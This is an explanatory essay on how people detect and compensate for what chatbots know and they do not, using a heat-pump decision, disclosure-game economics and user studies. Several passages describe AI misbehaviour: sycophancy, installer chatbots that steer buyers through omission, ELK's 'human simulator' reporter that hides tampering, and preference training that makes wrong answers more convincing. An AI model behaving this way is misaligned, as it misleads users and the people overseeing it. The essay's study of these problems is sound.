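# How well people notice and make up for what a conversational AI knows and they do not

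## What each side of the conversation knows

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a network trained first to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and then to give useful answers. People ask these programs about illness, law, money and housing, and on most such subjects the program can produce far more relevant material than the person asking. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to an exchange knows relevant things that the other does not.

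For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 92.7% had used a chatbot at least once. The national figure is probably lower, since the respondents came from an online panel and 89% of them rated their digital skills as good or very good. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC put the figure at 58%. On health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services, between 63% and 70% of Enock and Margetts's respondents trusted the accuracy of chatbot answers at least somewhat. On most topics they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more.

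### A boiler and a heat pump

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to replace their gas boiler with a heat pump, an electric machine that moves heat indoors from the outside air or the ground. They have two things in mind, the price of the machine and the fuel bills afterwards.

The model has more information about the subject, including how the facts relate to one another. A heat pump runs most efficiently when it heats water to a modest temperature. Cooler water gives off less heat in each radiator, so the house needs larger radiators or better insulation. The electricity tariff determines how much money the saved energy is worth, and a grant may change the price of the whole job. Someone who asks only about price and bills is asking about two quantities that depend on all these other factors.

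Researchers who test language models on this sort of decision supply a good deal more than two facts. In *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?* (2025) the model received 28 facts about each house, chosen from an original 389 because they matter for energy use and because most households readily know them. So the householder may well have the facts. What he lacks is the knowledge that they bear on the question, which is close to what *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM* (2026) describes as an expertise gap: homeowners without the technical literacy for a structured assessment, left to piece together fragmented sources. (The householder also knows things the chatbot does not, such as which bedroom is always cold.)

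### Credence goods

Economists were studying expert advice long before chatbots existed. A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. For example, a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair cannot tell whether a cheaper one would have worked. Medical, legal and financial services are also credence goods, and field studies have found many cases of overcharging and of work that leaves the problem unsolved.

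In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) put numbers to the standard model. Four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the seller can tell which. The big repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while the small repair costs 2 and fixes only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and staying at home is worth 1.6. The seller can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or doing the small repair and billing for the big one.

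With no rules in place, a purely self-interested seller always does the small repair and charges for the big one. Customers foresee this. If the bill is p, a customer's expected gain is 0.5 × (10 − p) − 0.5 × p = 5 − p, so with prices in whole numbers nobody pays more than 3. Competition drives the price to 3, each customer earns 2 on average, each seller earns 1, and the market produces 12 in total. If customers can see which repair the seller carried out, the bill must match the work. Customers can then compare the profit on each repair and avoid any seller who gains by picking the wrong one. Prices settle at 3 for the small repair and 7 for the big one, repairs are honest, customers earn 5 each, and the market produces 24.

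Half the value disappears in the market without rules, even though every customer understands the situation perfectly. Real people do somewhat better than theory predicts for selfish people, because some sellers are decent and some customers trust them. Still, the model shows that a customer can know all about the seller's advantage and have no idea whether he is being cheated.

A chatbot's answer is an unusual credence good. A mechanic works in one trade, displays a certificate and answers for bad work. A chatbot will discuss boilers, wills and skin rashes, so a good record on one subject is weak evidence about the next. Its prose is just as fluent when it is wrong, and it displays no credentials that would vary with the subject. Often nothing that happens later shows whether the answer was right. A house that costs somewhat more to heat than it needed to looks like any other house. The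 chatbot also doesn't normally sell the repair. That gives it less reason to mislead, but it also means the customer can't infer the seller's intentions from prices, which is the customer's best strategy in the model, and an answer can be wrong without any motive behind it.

### How large the gap is

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On 952 test questions covering general knowledge, factual look-up, long documents and detecting deception, individuals got 43.5% right and the model got 68.9%. A majority vote among the people who answered each question raised the human score only to 49.9%.

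The gap between people and the model varies by task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, individuals scored 38.3% and the model scored 68.2%. On transcripts from a game in which one player hides his role, individuals scored 77.8% and the model 81.7%, but the human majority scored slightly higher than the model, at 83.3%. Across the whole collection, people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

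GPT-5-mini is well behind the best current models, so these figures understate the gap for anyone using one of those. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the science questions, compared with 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could search the web. Benchmark questions differ from household ones, and an exam score measures the gap only where somebody has already asked the right question. A householder first has to work out what to ask.

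### Implicit world models

An implicit world model is the structured representation of a subject that a language model learns in training and uses without stating it. In the heat pump case, it would be whatever in the network links water temperature to radiator size, so that changing one changes the model's answer about the other.

The best-known evidence that training on sequences can produce such a thing comes from the board game Othello. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes, small auxiliary programs that read a given fact from a network's internal activity, and the probes recovered the full position. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Agentic Large Language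 Models* (2026), which recounts the experiment, cautions that the probes were nonlinear and flexible enough that they might have computed the board position themselves rather than read it from the network.

Such pictures can be incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on millions of simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly. Then they gave it a few examples of the forces acting on the planets and let it extrapolate. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have done this well, but its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best summarised them was nonsensical and differed for each sample of solar systems. In Othello, networks that nearly always chose legal moves tended to lump together different boards that allowed the same next moves, which was enough for the task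 they were trained to do. A chatbot with a similarly incomplete picture could answer the usual questions about heat pumps well and then fail on an unusual house, and its earlier answers would give no warning.

Those were small networks built for one task, and the leading chatbots look considerably more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a house is well insulated, a 90% chance that a heat pump saves money if it is, and a 30% chance if it is not. Its direct estimate of the chance that the pump saves money should then be 60%, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Potash put questions of this form, on other subjects, to seven current models in separate conversations. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from those implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and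 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Three others, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, showed substantial inconsistencies that survived rewording. A user who asks a single question would not see such inconsistencies. The comparison rests on only 95 items, but in every model the inconsistent answers also tended to be inaccurate.

### Whether the model knows anything

Some critics would say that a language model has no knowledge, so there is no asymmetry of knowledge.

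One version of the objection is empirical. Gurnee and Tegmark had shown that probes could recover the rough coordinates of cities from a language model's activity, as if the model held a map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that record only which words tend to appear near each other. These accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in the coordinates, against roughly 90% for the language model, so much of the "map" could be recovered from the words that appear near place names. Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe cannot settle whether a model has a world model. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a different kind of evidence. It tested seven models, now old, which defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts they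 had defined.

Better models might answer those points, but not the objection in Fenoglio (2026). *Asymmetric Communication* holds that knowing something involves being accountable for it, so that others can challenge the claim and the speaker bears the consequences if it fails. On this view, a language model is not accountable in this way, however capable it becomes. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes a more modest argument, granting that Othello-GPT acquired and used a representation of the board but denying that calling this a world model is enough to establish understanding.

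There is also a reasonable case that the best models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 judgments or decisions, including whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, about each of several hundred cases. For each case they used some of the answers to infer one number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the rest. The predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. If having a belief means acting in ways the belief predicts, the best models have beliefs, at least on problems like these.

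The householder does not need to settle whether the model knows that the radiators are too small. Even if Fenoglio is right and the model would merely produce that sentence when asked the right question, the householder still has a sentence that is true or false, that he cannot check just by thinking about it, and that comes from a system that does better on such questions than he would. If anything, Fenoglio's view makes his position harder, because on that view only the receiver enforces correctness, and here the receiver is the party who knows less. The dispute does matter when deciding whether to call a slanted answer a lie, because a lie requires a belief that the speaker contradicts.

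### What the gap can hide

The gap in knowledge can keep the householder from noticing when the chatbot is wrong, for example when it says a heat pump will run his present radiators as hot as the boiler did with no loss of efficiency.

An answer can also hide an omission. Every sentence about price and bills is correct, but the answer never mentions radiators. An alert listener can sometimes infer something from what is left out, but only if he has thought of the missing question.

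A chatbot's answer can also serve a hidden aim. A chatbot on an installer's website may steer a householder toward the machine the installer stocks. A general-purpose chatbot may favour an idea because he seems keen on it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The aim can affect what the answer asserts, leaves out or emphasises, so a householder who checks that each sentence is true has ruled out false statements but not misleading omissions or emphasis.

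Detection means noticing that a particular answer is false, incomplete or slanted. Compensation means acting to reduce the harm from the gap in knowledge, for example by checking the answer, giving it less weight or asking more questions. People can compensate without detecting a problem, as when a householder pays for an independent survey before signing even though he never suspected the chatbot was wrong. A householder who notices that two answers conflict but orders the pump anyway has detected a problem without compensating for it.

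People can also know that a gap exists without knowing where it lies. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about heating does so because they assume it has more information than they do, but that general awareness doesn't help them pick out the sentence about radiators. In Erlei and Meub's market without rules, customers are fully aware of the gap but can't tell where it lies, so they can compensate only by refusing every bill above 3. This protects them, but they also miss out on good repairs they would gladly have paid for.

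### Measuring how well people do

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Ann rejects 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Bilal also rejects 16 of the wrong answers, but he rejects 64 of the right ones too. In a study that counted only the errors caught, they would score the same. Ann has sensitivity, meaning that she can tell good answers from bad. Bilal is merely suspicious. He rejects four in five answers whether they are right or wrong, so he does no better than someone who rejects four in five at random. A warning label that made ordinary users reject answers as Bilal does would increase the number of errors they caught without helping them tell which answers to doubt.

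Calibration is how closely someone's confidence in their answers matches how often those answers are right. If Ann says she is 80% sure of each of 50 answers and 40 are right, she is well calibrated on them. If only 25 are right, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

A person can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, Bilal can learn that figure and give every answer a confidence of 80%. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well someone tells the answers apart. It is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If Ann rates two right answers 90 and 60, and two wrong ones 70 and 40, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so her AUC is 0.75. Bilal's pairs are all ties, which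 count as half, so his AUC is 0.5. A person can also have a perfect AUC and be poorly calibrated. Someone who gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has an AUC of 1 but is wildly overconfident about the wrong ones.

Reliance means acting on an AI's answer, whereas surveys like Enock and Margetts's measure trust, which is an attitude. A householder can tell a pollster that he has little faith in chatbots and still order the heat pump that one recommended. A measure of reliance also means little unless it is compared with the AI's accuracy. If the householder acts on nine answers out of ten and seven of the ten are right, he has acted on at least two wrong ones, and the harm depends on what those answers were about.

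## What a less informed listener can infer in theory

In the repair market that Erlei and Meub describe, customers know the sellers have the advantage but can protect themselves only by refusing large bills. A listener can do much better if the speaker has facts he could prove. Economists study this situation with disclosure games, in which the speaker, usually a seller, decides which facts to reveal to a buyer. The seller may keep quiet or speak vaguely, but he can't lie. Under certain conditions the buyer learns everything the seller knows, even though the seller would like to hide the product's faults.

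### How silence can reveal everything

Suppose the quality of a heat pump is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and a buyer pays whatever he expects the quality to be. If the seller says nothing, the buyer might guess the average, 50. But a seller whose pump is better than 50 would earn more by proving it, so only sellers with pumps below 50 would stay silent, and those pumps average 25. Sellers whose pumps are between 25 and 50 would then gain by proving their quality too, which lowers the average among silent sellers to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the buyer takes silence to mean a quality of 0.

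Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller leaves the label blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The buyer always assumes the worst case consistent with the label, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

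In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved the result with an argument about averages. A seller can always reveal his product's exact quality, so he never has to accept an estimate below it. Buyers who understand how sellers behave are right on average, and since they never underestimate a product, they can't overestimate one either. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

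The buyer doesn't need rival sellers or a second purchase for this to work. Grossman deliberately assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, which gives the seller the strongest reason to hide things. But the argument does rest on several other assumptions:

- The seller can't lie, and the buyer can check any statement for free.
- Explaining a fact and understanding it cost nothing.
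- The buyer knows that the seller has the information.
- The buyer knows which way the seller wants to push his estimate.
- The buyer is aware of every aspect of quality that matters.
- The buyer responds to small changes in his estimate, for example by paying slightly more.
- The buyer works through the reasoning, and he and the seller agree on what each fact implies.

Real buyers often don't reason this far. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) notes that buyers in experiments tend to stay too optimistic about what sellers leave out.

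### Costs, attention and yes-or-no decisions

Suppose proving quality costs the seller 10. If sellers above some quality t speak and the rest stay silent, the buyer's estimate after silence is t/2. A seller at t gets t − 10 by speaking and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t is 20, so every quality below 20 stays hidden. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) considers costs that only the speaker can observe, and concludes that uncertainty about them can even lead speakers to reveal bad news systematically.

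Much of the difficulty in conveying expert knowledge is teaching the listener enough to understand it. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. A patient choosing between two doctors would benefit from understanding that contribution, but explaining it might take four years of medical school. The doctor could quickly claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that would be hard to verify.

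A listener may also be unable to take in everything. Milgrom models a seller who has many facts and a buyer who can absorb only a few. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he heard. If a householder can absorb 5 facts out of 28, he gets the 5 most flattering and knows it. He is right to be wary of the other 23, but he can't tell whether the pump is slightly noisy or unbearably loud.

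Unravelling also requires that the seller gain from each small improvement in the buyer's estimate, and in many decisions he doesn't. Suppose the householder will order the pump if he expects its quality to be at least 40. If the seller says nothing, the householder's estimate stays at 50 and he orders, so no seller gains by speaking. In four cases out of ten, he buys a pump he would have refused had he known its quality. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses this type of game, in which the listener chooses among a limited number of actions.

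### When the speaker may not know

In Milgrom's game the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by making the buyer unsure how much information the seller has, but didn't pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price without changing the company's future earnings. He answered that shareholders can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

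To see how much this hides, let quality be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and let q be the chance that the speaker is uninformed. An uninformed speaker can't prove his ignorance and says nothing. An informed speaker reveals any quality above some threshold t and hides anything below it. A listener who hears nothing therefore has two cases to consider. With probability q the speaker is uninformed, and the expected quality is 1/2. With probability (1 − q)t the speaker is informed and hiding something, and the expected quality is t/2. Weighting the two cases gives the listener's estimate after silence:

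[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t]

A speaker whose quality is exactly t must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this estimate has to equal t. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) sets out the same condition for Dye's model in general form. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0

and the positive solution is t = (√q − q)/(1 − q), which simplifies to √q/(1 + √q). If there is a one in four chance that the speaker is uninformed, √q is 1/2 and t is 1/3, so the bottom third of qualities stays hidden.

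With this value of t, the listener hears nothing with probability √q, and in a share 1 − √q of those cases the speaker is concealing something.

| Chance the speaker is uninformed | Hidden qualities | How often the listener hears nothing | Share of silences that conceal something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | below 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | below 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

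When a few speakers are uninformed, many informed ones can hide bad news by staying silent. If only one speaker in a hundred is uninformed, one in ten stays silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. When the test shows low quality, he says nothing, and the buyer can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

Dye's listener is still right on average. At q = 1/4 he values every silent speaker's product at 1/3, which is too much for the worst products and too little for those of uninformed speakers, but correct for the group as a whole. In the terms of the previous section, he compensates without detecting anything. He must know q to do this, because silence is worse news when the speaker is more likely to be informed. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows this for a general version of the model.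 Suppose the listener thinks q is 25% when it is really 1%. He values silent speakers' products at 0.33, and informed speakers hide everything below that, so the products he hears nothing about are worth only about 0.18 on average.

### When the listener has not thought of the question

Dye's listener at least knows what the speaker hasn't told him, but the householder who asks about price and bills has never wondered whether his radiators are large enough. Economists call this unawareness, which is different from having a question in mind and not knowing the answer.

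In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) describe a product with two aspects of quality and a buyer who is aware of only one. Li and Schipper (2017) give a numerical version of such a game in *Disclosure under Unawareness*. The product has quality 2 or 3 and may have an extra feature, which is useful at quality 3 but harmful at quality 2. The buyer chooses between one and four units at $4 each. A buyer who doesn't know that the feature exists judges the product as if the feature were absent.

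If the product has quality 2 and the harmful feature, the buyer should buy one unit, for a payoff of 14. An unaware buyer buys two, expecting a payoff of 16, but gets 8. The seller collects $8 instead of $4, so he doesn't mention the feature. If the product has quality 3 and the useful feature, the seller does mention it, because an informed buyer buys four units instead of three. The buyer therefore hears only about the useful feature.

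A buyer who knew about the feature would have noticed that the seller said nothing about it, concluded that it was there and harmful, and bought one unit. The unaware buyer reasons just as well and works out the quality correctly, but he has no reason to treat the seller's message as incomplete. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) reaches the same result for product ratings. If a buyer doesn't know that ratings exist, a seller who doesn't show one leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged, so every seller with a below-average rating prefers not to show it. Laboratory results from Li and Schipper's game fitted the prediction, but Li and Schipper (2025) attribute this mainly to buyers who became confused when sellers raised the second dimension.

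*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) describes a case where nobody has an interest in telling a buyer what she has overlooked. The buyer offers contracts to a supplier without knowing his costs, and she has overlooked only the possibility that they are lower than she imagines. No supplier, whatever his costs, points this out to her.

Unlike the buyers in these games, a real householder might well suspect that heat pumps have complications he hasn't thought of. But he can't work out from a vague suspicion how far to discount what he heard. Dye's listener could arrive at one third only because he knew the range of possible qualities and the chance that the speaker was uninformed. The householder can ask what else matters, but then he depends on the speaker to answer fully.

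### Persuasion by explanation

Sometimes the listener already has all the facts and the speaker supplies only an explanation of them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call such an explanation a model, meaning an account of how probable different sets of facts would be. In their theory, the listener compares the explanations he has heard and adopts the one that makes the known facts most probable.

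A football club might lose for two seasons and then win for three. One explanation is luck, with an even chance of a win each season. This gives the exact record a probability of (1/2)^5, or 1/32, and predicts a 50% chance of a win next season. Another explanation is that a new manager took over in year three, and that the club always loses without him and always wins with him. This gives the record a probability of 1 and predicts another win. The listener adopts the second explanation because it makes the record 32 times as likely. If he checks the five results, he will find them all correct.

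But five seasons can produce 32 different records, and someone could invent a story afterwards for each one that gives it a probability of 1. A careful listener would also ask how plausible he found the story beforehand. If he had given this story about the manager a 1% chance and luck 99%, the record would raise the story's chance to only about 24%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listeners, by contrast, hold no prior opinions about explanations, can't invent any themselves, and don't allow for the speaker having chosen his after seeing the record.

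Less informed listeners have prior beliefs about the world, which limit what a speaker can persuade them of. The 2019 working paper of *Using Models to Persuade* describes an investor considering backing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If one rate applied throughout, the probability of this record is 1.7%, and the next company has a 57% chance of succeeding. If the rate changed after the second company, the probability of the record is 8.3%, and the next company's chance rises to 80%. The investor accepts the second explanation because it makes the record more likely, even though it is false in the example. However, he never becomes certain of success, because he knows that even good entrepreneurs sometimes fail.

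A second example in the working paper shows how tight the limit can be. An investor believes that 20% of managed funds are good, and that in any year 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns. He will invest in a fund if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. After one year of high returns, he puts the chance at 43% on his own. A broker might claim that good funds always have high returns and bad ones never do. The investor rejects this because high returns would then occur just 20% of the time, compared with 35% on his own account. But the broker can say that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time. This fits the facts as well as the investor's account does, and in the model the persuader wins ties. The chance rises to 57%, so he invests. Explanations that fit better tend to change beliefs less, because they make the facts unsurprising.

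A listener who hears both the true explanation and a false one can still be misled. When results are mostly chance, as in financial markets, the true explanation gives any particular record of results a low probability, and a false pattern often fits better. A longer record can increase the risk because it has more points at which something might have changed. Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, finds that even a benevolent source can do harm by disclosing everything, because a biased narrator can then reinterpret the data. Persuaders are also more effective when they can give each listener a different explanation in private, and people normally talk to chatbots in private.

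### Knowledge with no ready translation

The sellers in these games could state what they know in terms the buyer would understand, at least if he had enough time. An AI may know things that are harder to put into human terms, even if it is trying to help. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI safety.

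"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and people judge each plan by the forecast video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, could still produce a video that shows the diamond in place. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering, so the paper's goal is a way to ask it what happened.

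"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" represents both the predictor's knowledge and the person's as Bayes nets, networks in which each node stands for a fact about the world and arrows show which facts depend on which. The person's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Translating between the two is easy in this case, since it only requires finding the points where there is diamond and checking which of the person's options covers them.

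It is hard to train a program, called a reporter, to make such translations, because people can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on those situations. The direct translator converts what the predictor has represented into the person's terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If the diamond has been stolen but the video still shows it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

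A person who questions a human simulator gets back the conclusion he would have reached himself. He may well become more confident in it, because it appears to come from a system that knows more than he does.

Direct translation may also be hard to define. ARC describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty, and a follow-up, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, considers arbitrarily severe mismatches between the two sets of concepts. Heat pumps provide a mild example. A householder who has always had a boiler may think of a radiator as either big enough or too small. For someone who understands heat pumps, "Is my radiator big enough?" has no yes-or-no answer until somebody settles the water temperature and the other quantities linked to it. A good adviser would add this to the householder's understanding before answering his question.

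Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems reason in messier ways than a single Bayes net. They chose this simplification to look for a training method that works even in the worst case, not to predict how chatbots behave. On household subjects the mismatch is probably mild, since language models learned about heating largely from text people wrote for one another.

### Which assumptions fit a chatbot

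A chatbot on an installer's website comes closest to the seller in a disclosure game. The householder knows what the installer wants him to buy, so if the chatbot avoids a question about running costs, he can reasonably assume that they are high.

A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed interest in making a sale, so a listener can infer less from its silence. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to want a high estimate or a low one, and the householder can't tell which. If he takes silence to mean 50 out of 100, a speaker who wants a high estimate hides everything below 50, and one who wants a low estimate hides everything above it. The hidden qualities then average 50, so his guess is right on average and unravelling never starts. Each kind of speaker hides half of the possible qualities, and he learns nothing from silence. He would also be wrong to assume the worst whenever a chatbot leaves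 something out, since it may have done so to keep the answer short or because the point seemed irrelevant.

The rule against lying fits chatbots badly. Grossman justified it partly by assuming that honest sellers would guarantee their statements, so buyers could treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. By that standard, the householder should give a chatbot's claim weight only if he can check it. He can measure a radiator, but he can't easily verify that a certain pump suits old houses, a claim more like the one about the best ulcer doctor.

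Dye's assumption that the speaker may be uninformed is much more realistic for a chatbot. But Dye's uninformed speaker says nothing, while a chatbot that is unsure may answer anyway. The householder also can't easily learn q, because it varies by subject. The right correction depends on motive too. If a chatbot has no reason to hide bad news and is silent only when it doesn't know, the householder should stick with the average of 1/2 rather than mark it down to 1/3.

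Unawareness concerns what the householder has in mind, so it needs no special assumptions about the chatbot. In the economists' games, the seller keeps him unaware for profit. A chatbot could leave him unaware just by answering the question he asked. But a chatbot with nothing to sell has no reason to avoid mentioning the radiators, which would take one sentence. It can't mention everything, so it has to judge which of the 28 facts matter most in his case, and that judgment depends on what it knows about his house.

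## How people judge what a chatbot knows

A householder who asks a chatbot about a heat pump sees the answer but not the network that produced it. To judge how likely the answer is to be right, he may use cues such as how confident it sounds, how long it is, how hard the question seems, and how well the chatbot answered his last question. These cues are useful only if they correlate with accuracy, and some of them don't.

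### How sure the answer sounds

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and the probability of the option it picks tends to be higher when that option is right. These probabilities are a rough guide to the model's reliability, but users don't normally see them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches people through the model's text.

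The researchers gave multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, two early models from OpenAI and Google. They gave trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o. Each model produced an explanation with each answer. The 301 participants, all in the United States and mostly without special knowledge of the subjects, read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each participant judged 40 questions.

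In the first experiment, 122 of the participants saw the models' default explanations. The AUC values are below, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

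Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants rated the right one higher about six times in ten. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the others.

People were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers spread their questions across high and low levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to asking chatbots ordinary questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The AUC figures don't have this problem because they depend only on the order of the ratings.

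In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations that expressed one of three levels of confidence (not sure, somewhat sure or sure), with openings such as "I am not sure the answer is B". The 179 participants were less confident in the hesitant versions and more confident in the assured ones. So people can recognize expressions of doubt, but the default explanations in the first experiment gave them little chance to do so, because the wording didn't reflect how confident the model was.

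Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments in which the wording a participant saw happened to agree with the model's probability, rather than showing matched explanations to a new group. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the truth, and they told right answers from wrong ones better, though generally not as well as the model's probabilities did.

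Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A householder who doubts an answer can call an installer, but participants had to find a better answer themselves, and most didn't know enough to do so.

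### Length and explanations

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in the bare answer. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

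In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern with GPT-5, a much better model. Their 24 participants, most of them working professionals, judged 15 answers to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers left the reasoning intact but planted a wrong conclusion at the end. Participants spotted an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But different questions had answers of different lengths, so each figure comes from only a few questions, and some of those may have had more obvious errors. The margins of error are also wide (36% to 71% for the medium-length answers). The results are therefore weak evidence about the best length for an explanation.

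An explanation could still help by giving the reader something to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* with 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test in mathematics and reading. The students judged answers to competition mathematics problems, some with the model's reasoning and some without. They were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the reasoning. For three small AI models doing the same task, the reasoning raised accuracy from 55% to 85%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when they contain something the reader couldn't have worked out. If so, they should help a householder who knows nothing about heat pumps, provided the explanation exposes the error when the answer is wrong.

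To measure whether it does, they needed a score that doesn't reward people for simply accepting every answer. If a model is right on 90% of questions, someone who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. They therefore sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater could already tell without the explanation. They then average the rater's accuracy over the four groups with equal weight. Someone who accepts everything scores 1 on the two groups of right answers and 0 on the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

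Across seven models and five sets of questions, more accurate models tended to do worse on this score, mostly on wrong answers. The researchers also saw this decline in one small model, Tulu 3.1, after a training stage that taught it to give the kinds of answers raters prefer. Before that stage, its explanations let raters catch 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers that they had missed when they saw the answer alone. Afterwards, they caught 60%. Steyvers and colleagues had suggested that this could happen because people prefer detailed explanations, and training on those preferences may produce explanations that convince people whether or not the answer is right.

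These larger tests used AI models instead of people as raters, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the students'. Strong models also probably make their mistakes on harder questions, which the score only partly corrects for. Still, the trend is worrying because a better chatbot's wrong answers, though fewer, may each be harder for the householder to recognise.

Zhu and colleagues also tried wording that reflected the model's confidence, but it didn't help their raters. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, possibly because their raters had to say "right" or "wrong", while Steyvers's participants gave a percentage. A hint of doubt can lower an estimate from 90% to 75% without changing a right-or-wrong verdict. Adding information from outside the explanation did help. For mathematics, the researchers compared the answer with other attempts by the same model and pointed out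 the inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of a fact check.

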